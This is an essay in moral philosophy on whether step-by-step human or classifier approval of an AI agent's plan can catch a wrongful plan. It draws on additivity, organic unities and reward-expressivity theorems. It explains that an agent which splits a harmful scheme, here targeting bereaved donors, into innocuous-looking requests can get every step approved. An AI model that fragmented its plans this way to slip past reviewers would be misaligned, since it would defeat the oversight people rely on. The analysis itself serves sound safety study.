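# Can the moral acceptability of an AI plan be assessed piece by piece?

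## What approving a plan step by step assumes

An AI agent is a program, usually a large language model with access to software tools, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching a database, editing files, sending letters or paying bills. A goal stated in one sentence may take dozens of actions to reach. Some of those actions do harm if they go wrong, so many agents stop at certain points and wait for a person to say yes or no. This safeguard assumes that morally judging every action in a series is enough to judge the series. Many philosophers deny this, and they were debating how the value or permissibility of a whole depends on its parts before computers existed.

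A *plan* is an ordered series of actions for reaching a goal. A *step* is one action in a plan, small enough for a reviewer to consider by itself. An action is *permissible*, or acceptable, if it is not morally wrong. A reviewer using *stepwise approval* accepts or rejects each step before the agent carries it out, while a reviewer using *whole-plan approval* accepts or rejects the complete plan.

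### From a goal to a request for approval

The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a basic cycle in which an agent gathers context, takes an action, and observes the outcome. The outcome then becomes context for the next round. Some agents add a planning stage. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) describe a design they call Plan-and-Execute, in which one model breaks the task into subtasks and identifies the dependencies between them, and other models carry out the subtasks. The next step can depend on the result of an earlier subtask, so the full list of steps may not exist when the first one needs approval.

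An agent usually asks a person for approval only after automatic rules have sorted its actions. Huang and Zhou describe a gate with three stages: rules that block dangerous actions, rules that let low-risk actions through, and a person who decides on the rest. Products differ a good deal in how much they leave to the person. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, lists three programming agents that require confirmation for sensitive operations such as file edits and commands, and four browser agents that ask only at high-risk moments such as logging in or paying. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks before checkout, while Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, goes ahead without asking once it has its instructions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a description of a platform for scientific computing, presents a scale of settings. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes. At "approve",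 the default, it works freely inside the user's project but needs approval for riskier changes and for every workflow it submits, and at "autopilot" it acts without asking.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, offers both kinds of approval. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent in Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, it first does research and writes a plan, which the user normally has to approve before any editing starts. The user can then still ask to see each edit. In August 2026 Anthropic began making a third arrangement the default, in which a second model, a classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. The classifier has some context about what the user asked for, but it still passes or blocks one action at a time.

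### Two plans

Suppose a charity tells an agent to raise money before the end of the week. The agent first pulls a list of donors over 80, which a charity might want for an everyday reason such as printing their letters in larger type. It then looks up which of those donors were recently widowed, which a considerate charity would want to know so that it can stop addressing mail to the spouse who died. Finally, it sends these widowed donors a letter asking for a gift by Friday. Appeals with deadlines are also common, for instance when a sponsor has offered to match gifts made by a certain date. A reviewer who sees these three requests an hour apart, among forty others, has no obvious reason to refuse any of them, even though the plan as a whole preys on the bereaved.

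The Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025), which covers charities in the UK, bars fundraisers from taking advantage of a donor's vulnerable circumstances (rule 5.2.2) or putting undue pressure on anyone to give (rule 1.1.2). Neither rule prohibits a particular step. The regulator's guide to the code, *Donors in vulnerable circumstances*, warns charities against assuming that an adult is vulnerable because of age, but includes difficult life events among the possible causes of vulnerability. The breach therefore comes from using knowledge of a death to press for money, not from selecting donors by age or knowing about the death.

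The setting is also plausible. *New guidance to support charities using AI in fundraising* (James) cites a survey in which 76% of charities were using AI in 2025, up from 61% a year earlier. Civil Society's *Regulator urges charities to publish AI fundraising policies amid bad actor fears* reports that the regulator wants an "adequate level of human oversight" of such uses. A charity that had a person review all three requests might well believe it had provided that oversight.

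In the second example, by contrast, a step that is wrong by itself is acceptable as part of the plan. An agent working for a health insurer cancels some patients' care provider, which by itself would leave sick people without care. Its next step enrols the same patients, who have agreed to the move, with a better provider from the same day. In medical ethics, whether a physician may withdraw from a case already depends on what else the physician does. *Terminating a Patient-Physician Relationship* (2022), an opinion in the American Medical Association's code, requires the physician to give enough notice for the patient to find another doctor, and to help with the transfer where appropriate. The agent should often enrol patients first and cancel afterwards, but it can't if the insurer's system allows each patient only one provider at a time.

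Computer scientists have turned something close to the charity case into a test. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, wrote 600 tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. The session page gives the temperature of the hot tub as 40 °C; the client's record, on another page, shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Write I for the instruction, o₁ to oₙ for the screens the agent sees, and harm(·) for a careful reader's judgement on whether going ahead would harm the person concerned. Every task then has to meet these conditions:

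harm(I) = false

harm(oᵢ) = false, for every i

harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true

To check the second condition, the researchers showed annotators single pages. The annotators flagged 2 of 144 pages from harmful tasks and 3 of 144 from their harmless twins, so seeing one page did not help them tell the two apart. The parts in this test are facts on screens, whereas the charity's are actions, but in both cases the parts look harmless when judged separately.

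### Soundness and completeness

If stepwise approval is to give the right verdict on plans, two conditions must hold.

- *Soundness*: if every step passes, the plan is acceptable.
- *Completeness*: if the plan is acceptable, every step passes.

The charity plan is a counterexample to soundness, and the care plan is a counterexample to completeness. An unsound procedure approves wrongs, while an incomplete one blocks useful work. Incompleteness also does less visible harm, because a reviewer who keeps seeing steps that look bad but turn out fine may learn to approve such steps in the hope that something later will justify them.

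Two principles from moral philosophy seem to support these conditions, but even if both are true, they do not establish what stepwise approval requires. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010), a paper on how absolute moral rules apply under uncertainty, states both. According to the *Two Rights* principle, if A is permissible whether or not one does B, and B is permissible whether or not one does A, then doing both is permissible. According to the *Two Wrongs* principle, if A is wrong whether or not one does B, and B is wrong whether or not one does A, then doing both is wrong. (Huemer's word is "appropriate", which also covers what is best to do.) Both principles seem nearly obvious, although small risks that add up are a problem for the first, and harms that cancel out are a problem for the second.

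Much of the difficulty comes from the words "whether or not", which Huemer includes in Two Rights because of cases like the following. A bomb disposal officer can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but if she cuts both it explodes. The case doesn't refute Two Rights, because cutting the red wire is permissible only if she doesn't also cut the blue one. The principle doesn't apply to the charity plan for the same reason. Sending the Friday letter is permissible if the agent sends it to donors in general, but wrong if the agent has just picked out the newly widowed. The principle would apply only if the reviewer approved each step as acceptable whatever else the agent does. In a ten-step plan, that would mean vouching for each step under all 512 combinations of the other nine steps happening or not, which nobody does by clicking "approve".

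An earlier version of Two Wrongs, from Huemer's *A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (2009), is closer to what a reviewer does because it takes the two acts in order. If A is wrong, and B is also wrong given A, then the pair is wrong. Two Rights can be written the same way: if A is permissible, and B is permissible given A, then the pair is permissible. A reviewer who remembers the earlier approvals can judge in this order, and would probably stop the charity's letter, though by then the agent has compiled its list of grieving widows and widowers. Remembering earlier approvals doesn't help with cancelling the care provider, because what makes that step acceptable has not happened yet.

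Two Wrongs is also weaker than completeness. It applies only to plans in which both steps are wrong, so it implies only that an acceptable pair does not consist of two steps that are each wrong regardless of the other. Completeness requires that a single failed step be enough to make the plan unacceptable, which is much harder to believe. In the care example, only the cancellation fails by itself, since enrolling patients with a better provider is unobjectionable. The plan therefore violates completeness but is consistent with Two Wrongs.

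Another principle in the 2009 paper, which Huemer calls Individuation Independence, poses a problem for stepwise approval in general. According to this principle, whether some behaviour is permissible cannot depend on whether it counts as one action or several. Stepwise verdicts do depend on this. If the agent had written a single command to find widowed donors over 80 and send them the Friday letter, the reviewer would have seen the whole scheme and refused it. When the agent splits the same conduct into three requests, the reviewer approves them all. So whoever divides the plan into steps, whether a software designer or the agent itself, has some control over the moral verdict, which nobody should have if Huemer's principle is right.

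### Three questions that are easy to confuse

How good a plan is, whether it is permissible, and whether a reviewer can tell are separate questions. People often mistake an argument about one for an argument about another.

The charity's plan might be very good in the sense that it raises more money than any alternative and the money buys vaccines. Many people would still think it wrong to get the money that way. Conversely, a charity that posts a dull appeal in the wrong month has a poor plan but wrongs nobody. Some moral theories tie the first two questions closely together, especially those on which the right act is whichever has the best results, but this is a substantive claim of those theories, not a matter of definition.

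The third question is about people and interfaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. People may see more when they see the whole plan, but these figures don't establish that, because most single requests probably concern routine, safe commands, and a user can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex. Such figures, and experiments on approval generally, are evidence about whether reviewers notice a bad plan, but they cannot settle whether what makes the plan bad could be found in any single step.

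A reviewer who never tired and judged each step correctly on its own would still approve all three steps in the charity case, so inattention is not the root cause of the problem there.

### Why a proof is different

In mathematics, checking each piece is enough to establish the whole. A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, such as the rule that derives "q" from "p" and "if p then q". The rules preserve truth, so any line derived from true lines is also true. If the axioms are true, there can be no first false line, so every line is true, including the theorem at the end. A computer can check ten thousand lines this way without any representation of where the proof is heading.

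A proof can be checked line by line because a valid line stays valid whatever comes after it. Later lines can't make up for an invalid one either, since it ruins the proof as it stands even if the theorem is true. In a plan, a later action can make an earlier one wrong or make up for it. The letter to the bereaved changes what the harmless-looking search of the records was for, and the enrolment makes up for the cancellation.

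Huemer compares Two Rights to an axiom from Georg Henrik von Wright's 1956 work on the logic of obligation and permission. But a logical system assumes its axioms without proving them, so the comparison doesn't settle the dispute over whether permissions combine in that way.

Proof checking also depends on context, but each step of a fully written-out proof lists the earlier lines it relies on, so the checker can ignore the rest. A request to approve a letter comes with no such list. The reviewer would have to work out that a records search two requests ago matters and that the thirty-odd other things the agent did that morning don't.

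## The view that the values of the parts add up

If the value of a plan were the sum of the values of its steps, a reviewer could check the plan piece by piece, much as a computer checks a proof. *Additivity* is the general claim that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose that additivity is true and that, as some moral theories hold, a plan is acceptable if it does at least as much good as harm. Then if no step has a negative value, the total can't be negative either, so the plan is acceptable.

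If the values of a plan's steps add up, a reviewer has to keep a running total instead of passing or failing each step separately. Suppose that cancelling the patients' care provider has a value of −8 and enrolling them with a better one has a value of +10. The plan is worth +2, but a reviewer who rejects every step with a negative value would block it.

### Why add?

People often deliberate by listing considerations and weighing them. A toothache counts in favour of going to the dentist, the bill counts against, and they act on whichever weighs more. Additivity is the view that considerations literally have weights that add up. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, ultimately rejects the view but grants that it is simple to work with and that it explains why considerations seem to conflict.

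If the values of the parts added up, value would also be measurable the way length is. The length of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their lengths, and only the choice of unit is arbitrary. If value worked like this, "twice as good" would have a definite meaning, and so would the instruction to bring about as much good as possible.

Finally, additivity supports a method that moral philosophers often use, which is to compare two cases that differ in a single factor. If one case is worse, that factor must be what makes it worse. And if the factor always contributes the same amount, one well-chosen pair of cases is enough to find out what it contributes everywhere.

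### The formal condition

Write a∘c for a joined with c. An additive measure of value is a function f that gives each thing a number, such that for all a, b and c:

1. f(a) > f(b) exactly when a is better than b
2. f(a∘c) = f(a) + f(c)

These two conditions imply *monotonicity*, the condition that a is better than b exactly when a∘c is better than b∘c. The derivation takes four steps, each of which also works in reverse:

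- a is better than b exactly when f(a) > f(b), by condition 1.
- f(a) > f(b) exactly when f(a) + f(c) > f(b) + f(c), by arithmetic.
- That holds exactly when f(a∘c) > f(b∘c), by condition 2.
- And that holds exactly when a∘c is better than b∘c, by condition 1 again.

Length passes this test. If one rod is longer than another, gluing the same piece onto both won't change which is longer.

The charity's plan is a counterexample to this view. Let a be a letter asking for a gift by Friday, b a thank-you letter, and c the step of picking out the newly widowed donors. In an ordinary mailing, a is better than b because it brings in money for vaccines and harms nobody. Once the agent has picked out the newly widowed, b is better. The first judgement requires f(a) > f(b). The second requires f(b) + f(c) > f(a) + f(c), and therefore f(b) > f(a), so no numbers can satisfy both. Giving c a huge negative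 value doesn't help, since c belongs to both plans and cancels out. It would only make the thank-you letter to the bereaved look terrible as well.

### Looking for the missing part

In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz responds to examples like this by arguing that the list of parts is incomplete. Schwarz likes cycling and likes listening to music but dislikes doing both at once, because it is then impossible to focus on either. Schwarz cared about focus all along, and once it is on the list, the values of the parts add up to the value of the whole. An example that goes back to Kant can be answered the same way. Happiness seems to make things better when a virtuous person has it and worse when a vicious person does, but if getting what one deserves is a separate value, happiness itself need not change from good to bad.

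Schwarz treats additivity less as a hypothesis than as a rule for thinking about value. If swapping one component for another sometimes improves the total and sometimes worsens it, one should go back and look for the component one has missed. When no such reversals remain, a mathematical theorem guarantees that additive numbers exist, given some technical assumptions. (A reader pointed out that one of these, a kind of continuity, might fail if the happiness of deserving people always mattered more than that of undeserving people. Schwarz agreed that it might.)

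For the charity, the missing component is presumably whether the plan exploits someone's grief. Including it may well mean that the values still add up, but they now add up over morally important features, some of which belong only to the plan as a whole. This doesn't help the reviewer, because exploiting grief isn't one of the steps, so the agent never submits a request to do it.

### Brown on when additivity matters

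Rescues like this are so easy that Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that for many kinds of parts additivity rules out nothing anyone cares about. On this view, additivity matters only when the parts are "complete", meaning they can exist without belonging to a larger whole. A bicycle pedal is complete, but being red isn't, because nothing can be red without being scarlet, crimson or some other particular shade.

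Brown's main example of incomplete parts is propositions. One proposition is part of another if the second entails it, so the smallest parts are propositions that rule out a single complete outcome. Brown proves that whatever values one gives to the complete outcomes, one can work backwards to values for these smallest parts that add up correctly. With n outcomes, the part that rules out outcome i gets the value

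[(2 − n) × (value of outcome i) + (sum of the values of the other outcomes)] ÷ (n − 1).

Here is the method applied to the charity, using the numbers that Brown uses for the Kantian example:

| Outcome | Value of the outcome | Value of ruling it out |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline letter to donors in general | 6 | −2 |
| Thank-you letter to donors in general | 4 | 0 |
| Thank-you letter to the newly widowed | 2 | 2 |
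| Deadline letter to the newly widowed | 0 | 4 |

Each outcome rules out the other three, so its value should be the sum of the other three's numbers in the last column. For the first row that is 0 + 2 + 4 = 6, and the other rows work too. The ranking that the additive measure couldn't represent earlier is now additive. But the parts are claims such as "it is not the case that the deadline letter goes to the newly widowed", which can't be true unless some more specific outcome makes it true. Brown thinks the values of such parts have no practical importance. If so, additivity doesn't limit any values that do have practical importance, because it doesn't limit the values of the complete outcomes.

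Complete parts are different. One can cut a painting into quarters and hang one of them on the wall, or perform the introduction to a song and stop. In such cases additivity is a real claim, and Brown finds it implausible, at least for objects like paintings. A painting may be good because its two halves contrast, though neither half contains any contrast. (G. E. Moore had warned against assuming additivity as early as 1903.)

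Most steps of a plan are like the introduction to the song, in that they can occur without the rest. An agent can pull the list of donors over 80 and do nothing further. Stepwise approval guarantees that this is possible, since the reviewer may refuse the next request. There are exceptions, such as an enrolment that is possible only after the cancellation. Brown also discusses only the value things have in themselves, and a database search probably has none. But a step that can happen alone can also have consequences alone, as when a cancellation with no enrolment after it leaves patients without a care provider. So for most steps additivity is a substantive claim, and the charity example counts against it.

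### The additive fallacy

Shelly Kagan attacked the method of paired cases in his 1988 article "The Additive Fallacy". One of the best-known pairs, which Brown retells, comes from James Rachels. A man sets out to drown his cousin and does so. Another man sets out to drown his cousin, finds him already drowning, and stands by while he dies. Neither man seems morally worse, although one killed and the other let die. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in euthanasia either.

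Kagan objects that this conclusion needs a hidden premise, that a factor has the same moral weight wherever it appears. The pair may show that the difference has no weight when both men want the cousin dead, but it could still have some when a doctor is trying to do right by a patient. Reviewers can easily reason as Rachels did. Last month the charity looked up its widowed donors to take their dead spouses' names off the envelopes, which harmed no one. A reviewer who approves the same search today because it was harmless then is assuming that the search always has the same weight.

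Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, accepts that the importance of a consideration varies with context but thinks that the weights of considerations can still be added. Each consideration has a default weight, which other facts can increase, reduce or cancel. For example, a promise normally gives a person a reason to keep it, but perhaps gives none if it was made under duress. Tucker adds up the "embedded" weights, which already take the context into account. Similarly, three children weigh less in space than at home, but in either place their combined weight is the sum of their individual weights.

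In Tucker's test case, a benefit to either Bert or Ernie alone gives a reason of weight 10, but a benefit to both gives a total weight of 18 rather than 20. Tucker argues that the weights still add up, because each benefit reduces the other's weight from 10 to 9.

Two restrictions deal with other cases where the values seem not to add up. First, only basic reasons count. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, yet together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because rain makes heat more bearable. The basic reason is how miserable the run would be. Second, no weight may count twice, just as one doesn't add the weight of a phone's processor to the weight of the phone.

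Dalia Drai worries that adjustments like these could explain away any counterexample. Tucker replies that the adjustments must be systematic, so that a fact that changes a reason's weight in one case must do so in a wide range of cases. That seems a fair answer, if a limited one. In the charity's case, it would mean that a person's recent bereavement weakens the case for pressing them to do anything, which is plausible.

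But if weights change with context, a pair of cases shows only what a factor contributes in that context, so additivity no longer supports the general use of paired cases. Keeling considers it central to the additive view that one can assess the weight of each reason independently of the others. The reply also requires giving this up, because Bert's 9 depends on Ernie.

One of Keeling's examples shows how little the stricter view can handle. A bomb that would destroy all life explodes if two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, are in opposite positions. Both are now up, and at each switch a villain is trying to get past the guards to flip it. People ought to panic if exactly one villain gets through. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights in favour of panicking if the London and Chicago villains, respectively, get through. If a villain doesn't get through, the same weight counts against panicking.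 People ought not to panic if both villains get through, so w₁ + w₂ < 0. They also ought not to panic if neither does, so −w₁ − w₂ < 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 < 0, so no such weights exist.

Keeling admits that an additivist can answer this example by saying that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will explode. Two courtroom cases are harder to answer. A witness who saw only one of two defendants enter a bank should say no if asked whether she saw both, and yes if asked whether she saw at least one. On the additive model, what she saw and what she didn't see balance exactly in both cases, so any fixed rule about ties gives the wrong answer in one of them. The rule could vary with the question, but then something besides the weights would help determine what she ought to say.

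### From one act to many steps

Tucker and Keeling both write about the considerations for and against a single act. For the charity's letter, these might be the money it would raise, the pressure it would put on people and the state those people are in. The plan's steps are the two searches and the letter, and each is an act with its own considerations. Even if Tucker is right about each act, it doesn't follow that the values of the acts add up to the value of the plan. A reviewer can use his view to judge the letter in light of the earlier searches, but not to combine that judgement with the judgements of the searches.

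Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, does combine steps by adding. After each action the agent receives a number, its reward, and it learns to make the expected total as large as possible. Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a course of action that earns r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on gets the score

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that maximising total reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. The standard kind of reward is a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience and not on what came before. A reviewer with no memory would likewise score each step of a plan without considering the earlier ones.

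Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. In one example, an agent faces two situations in turn and can take action 1 or action 2 in each. The task is to take a different action in each situation. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rewards for the two actions in the first situation, and q₁ and q₂ those in the second, after any discount.

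- Taking action 1 and then 2 must beat taking 1 twice: p₁ + q₂ > p₁ + q₁, so q₂ > q₁.
- Taking action 2 and then 1 must beat taking 2 twice: p₂ + q₁ > p₂ + q₂, so q₁ > q₂.

As in the charity case, the contradiction arises because the better second action depends on the first. An agent that must keep moving in one direction on a grid, but can choose which direction, has the same problem.

Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, 200 for each setting, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. But random sets are a poor guide to how often moral preferences would have no matching reward. The researchers also found an efficient procedure that constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists. Its input is a list of the acceptable behaviours, so somebody has to judge complete behaviours before the procedure can assign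 numbers to the steps.

### The exact conditions

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out when step rewards can represent preferences over whole histories (full records of what an agent observed and did) and over lotteries between histories. A Markov reward, with a discount that may differ from step to step, can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory.

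- *Completeness*: of any two options, at least one is as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting a step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

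If all five hold, the value u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

For any two continuations a and b, it follows that

u(t·a) − u(t·b) = γ(t)[u(a) − u(b)].

Since γ(t) is never negative, an earlier step can shrink or remove the difference between two continuations, but can't reverse it. In the charity example, picking out the newly widowed reverses the difference between the deadline letter and the thank-you letter, so no Markov reward on those steps can represent the example, with or without discounting.

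A plain sum, with no discounting, also requires the difference to stay the same whatever comes first. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already shown that this takes an extra additivity axiom. Without it, even preferences that ignore the past may need a second signal that multiplies later rewards.

Goals with limits can also fail by violating independence. Suppose an agent should raise as much money as possible while keeping expected harm below some level. It prefers A to B because only A stays below the limit. If each is mixed with the same chance of a harmless third option, both mixtures may stay below the limit. If B raises more money, the agent then prefers the mixture with B, but independence requires its preference to stay the same.

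Later work has built on the theorem. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the hypothesis as settled, given the hypothesis's own assumptions. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate both results and add a warning about assembling behaviour from pieces. For example, a rat has two best routes to a big cheese, one by way of a small blue cheese and the other by way of a small pink one. Averaging the two routes may send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones.

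There is a simple way around the five conditions, which Bowling and colleagues point out themselves. Let the reward for a step be the change it makes to the value of the whole history so far:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

Adding up these rewards cancels everything except the value of the complete history, so the sum is always right if the first four conditions hold. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same construction to turn a score for a whole sequence into scores for its steps. In the charity's case, the two searches might get 0 each and the letter −10. But whoever assigns the −10 has to remember both searches and judge all three steps together. Bowling and colleagues note that a real agent or observer may not be able to remember the full history.

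A less demanding repair is to carry forward only the facts that matter. In the example with two actions, recording which action the agent took first is enough. The charity's system could label any mailing list compiled by searching for recent deaths, and the score for a deadline letter could then depend on the label. Schwarz's missing component and Tucker's adjusted weights serve much the same purpose. But someone has to decide that bereavement is worth recording before the agent asks to send the letter, and nobody can tell from a request to look up widowed donors what the next request will be.

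## The view that a whole can be better or worse than its parts suggest

When the values of the parts don't add up to the value of the whole, Schwarz advises looking again for a part one has missed. But perhaps no part is missing, and the charity's plan is bad even though its two searches and its letter are harmless. The British philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of a whole often differs from the sum of the values of its parts. He called such a whole an *organic unity*.

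### Moore's principle

Moore introduces the idea in the book's first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, with the example of seeing something beautiful. A beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little value, or none. Awareness can't be worth much by itself either, since people spend much of the day aware of things that hardly matter. Yet Moore thinks being aware of a beautiful object has great value.

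This claim is about *intrinsic* value, the value something has in itself, apart from its effects. Moore therefore distinguishes the parts of a good thing from the means to it. A good thing can't exist without its parts, but it could exist exactly as before without a means if the laws of nature changed so that the means was no longer necessary. By this test, the charity's search for widowed donors is arguably only a means, because the agent could have taken the names from newspaper obituaries without changing the scheme. Choosing people because they are grieving is part of the scheme itself, so a reviewer who refuses the search blocks only one way of carrying out the scheme.

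A plan's effects can also make it look like an organic unity when it isn't one. If the letter upsets the widowed donors, their distress is a bad result that one can subtract like any other. But if they all give gladly and never regret it, anyone who still thinks badly of the plan is objecting to the combination itself.

In a later chapter, *The Ideal*, Moore discusses cases in which adding up the parts gets even the direction wrong. One is the punishment of a vicious person. Vice is bad and so is pain, but Moore thinks that vice followed by pain can be better than vice alone. To describe this, Moore distinguishes the value something has *as a whole*, which belongs to the combination and to none of its parts, from its value *on the whole*, which is the final total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* puts this as a formula. If two parts are worth a and b, and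 their combination is worth c as a whole, then

value on the whole = a + b + c.

Suppose the vice is worth −6, the pain −3 and the combination +5. The total is −4, which is still bad but less bad than unpunished vice at −6. If the pain were worth −8, the total would be −9 and the punishment would have made things worse. Moore likewise says that the pain must not be too intense.

Moore's other case is pleasure in someone else's pain. Pleasure seems good, so the additive view implies that things are better if someone enjoys suffering that is happening anyway, as Heathwood (2013) points out in *Organic Unities*. Moore thinks the enjoyment makes things worse, and that greater enjoyment makes them worse still. The suffering itself doesn't seem to explain this judgment, since it is the same however much the onlooker enjoys it, and Moore finds cruelty just as odious when the suffering is imaginary.

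Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, assigns values to such a case: +5 for the pleasure and −15 for the combination as a whole, which gives −10 on the whole. If the pleasure doubles to +10, the total gets worse only if the value of the combination as a whole falls below −20. Improving one part can therefore make the whole worse. Something similar could happen at the charity. A warmer letter is better for donors in general, but when it goes to the newly widowed, its warmth is part of what makes it exploitative.

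These cases depend on views about desert and cruelty that some people reject. Roderick Chisholm, a later defender of organic unities, gives an example that avoids those views. Let a and c be two paintings that look exactly alike, and b a piece of music. Suppose contemplating a is slightly better than contemplating b. Contemplating c and b still seems better than contemplating c and a, because the second painting offers nothing new. If so, monotonicity fails, since adding c to each option reverses their order. Heathwood notes that critics can reply that variety matters only because it prevents boredom, and boredom is an effect.

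Chisholm also distinguished organic unities from what he called mere sums. In a mere sum, a bad part can outweigh the good ones, whereas an organic unity *defeats* the value of a part by reducing, cancelling or reversing it. A reviewer who searches the charity's three requests for one that outweighs the others is treating the plan as a mere sum.

### Two ways of scoring one plan

In 1998, Thomas Hurka distinguished two accounts of where the extra value or disvalue of an organic unity is located. On Moore's own reading, each part keeps its value in every whole, and the combination adds or subtracts value. On the *conditionality view*, which Christine Korsgaard has defended, the parts become better or worse according to the whole they belong to. Kant's view of happiness is an early version of the conditionality view.

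The charity's plan can illustrate both readings. Suppose the first search, done alone, is worth +1 because it shows some consideration for elderly readers. The second is a routine look-up worth 0, and the letter, an honest appeal in a good cause, is worth +2. Suppose also that the whole plan is worth −10, leaving aside the vaccines the money buys. The steps add up to +3, so the difference to be explained on each reading is 13.

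| | Alone | In the plan, on Moore's reading | In the plan, on the conditionality view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the list of donors over 80 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Look up who was recently widowed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send the letter asking for a gift by Friday | +2 | +2 | −11 |
| The combination as a whole | | −13 | |
| Total | +3 | −10 | −10 |

Moore could not accept the last column, because he held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what it is like in itself, so putting it next to something else can't change that value. He compared the opposite view to arguing that because two stones are two, each stone must also be two. In his view, the value people say an arm has "as part of the body" belongs to the body, of which the arm is only a part.

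Some earlier philosophers, such as F. H. Bradley, also believed that wholes differ in value from the sum of their parts. They concluded that the parts lose their separate values in the whole, so nobody can work out its value from theirs. Moore still adds up the values of the parts, but he also adds a value for their combination.

Hurka argues that the two readings can always agree on the total value, because the conditionality view can assign to one of the parts whatever value Moore assigns to the combination. The choice between them still affects how one should feel about the parts. When a vicious person suffers a deserved punishment, the conditionality view implies that the suffering has become good, so the fitting response is satisfaction alone. Hurka finds that hard to believe. A decent onlooker would be glad of the justice and sorry about the pain, which makes sense if the pain is still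 bad.

In other cases the conditionality view seems more natural. On Moore's reading, a sadist's enjoyment has some good in it, though that good is outweighed. Zimmerman can't see anything in the enjoyment to celebrate. The charity's letter seems more like the enjoyment than the punishment. People who knew how the agent had chosen the recipients would probably think the letter was the nastiest part of the plan, and few would think it was at least a decent appeal.

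Zimmerman himself thinks "John is pleased" describes too little to have any value, good, bad or neutral. Only a fuller description, such as "John is pleased at Mary's pain", has one. He calls the thin description *evaluatively inadequate*. Brown turns this into a test: a description has a value only if every way for it to be true is equally good. "Send the deadline letter to the attached list" fails the test, because the list might contain donors in general or only the newly bereaved. If Zimmerman is right, a reviewer who sees only that request should record that it has no score yet, rather than +2 or −11, but few approval screens offer that option.

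### Do the parts really change?

*Are there organic unities?* (Dancy, 2003) argues from a link between values and reasons that a part's value can change from one whole to another. Hooker (2013) outlines this argument in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book about Jonathan Dancy's work.

- Take a valuable whole with a necessary part that has no value by itself.
- People have reason to preserve the whole, and therefore to preserve that part of it.
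- If people have reason to preserve something, it has value.
- So the part has value in this whole, although it has none outside it.

The same reasoning should apply to bad wholes. Once the agent has picked out the newly widowed, a reviewer has reason to stop the letter, so the letter must be bad in that context.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply that Dancy's own theory conflicts with the third step. Dancy distinguishes what makes something valuable from the background conditions that allow it to be valuable. People also have reason to protect those conditions, but Dancy doesn't infer from this that they are valuable.

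The charity's figures support the reply. Refusing only the letter would raise the total from −10 to +1, a gain of 11. Refusing only the second search would leave a deadline letter to donors over 80 in general and raise the total to +3, a gain of 13. If each step were as bad as the gain from refusing it, the letter would score −11 and the second search −13. With +1 for the first search, the plan would total −23 rather than −10, so the strength of a reason to stop a step evidently doesn't always measure how bad the step is.

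Brown had criticised Dancy on other grounds in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007). If additivity is true and a thing has the same value in every context, the value of a whole is the sum of the fixed values of its parts. Brown considers that result absurd and concludes that one of the two claims must be false. Moore rejects additivity, while Dancy lets a thing's value change with its context. Brown sides with Moore, partly because Dancy's view gives a thing one value when it stands alone and others when it is part of something larger, and Brown considers the extra values redundant.

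*Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism* (Fletcher 2010) uses an example to argue that neither Moore's view nor Dancy's is simpler. A man enjoys believing that a colleague admires him, and his pleasure seems better if the colleague really does admire him than if the colleague loathes him. Dancy can say this directly, by giving the pleasure different values in the two cases. Moore has to keep the pleasure's value fixed at, say, +5 and value the combinations separately: perhaps +20 for the pleasure with real admiration, +3 with indifference and −10 with loathing. Moore therefore needs an extra combination for every extra value that Dancy gives the pleasure.

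Fletcher also thinks Moore's view misidentifies what people are judging. When people learn that a punished man was innocent, they seem to revise their opinion of the same punishment rather than start judging a different object. Fletcher doesn't regard this objection as decisive and concludes only that the case for Moore's view is unproven.

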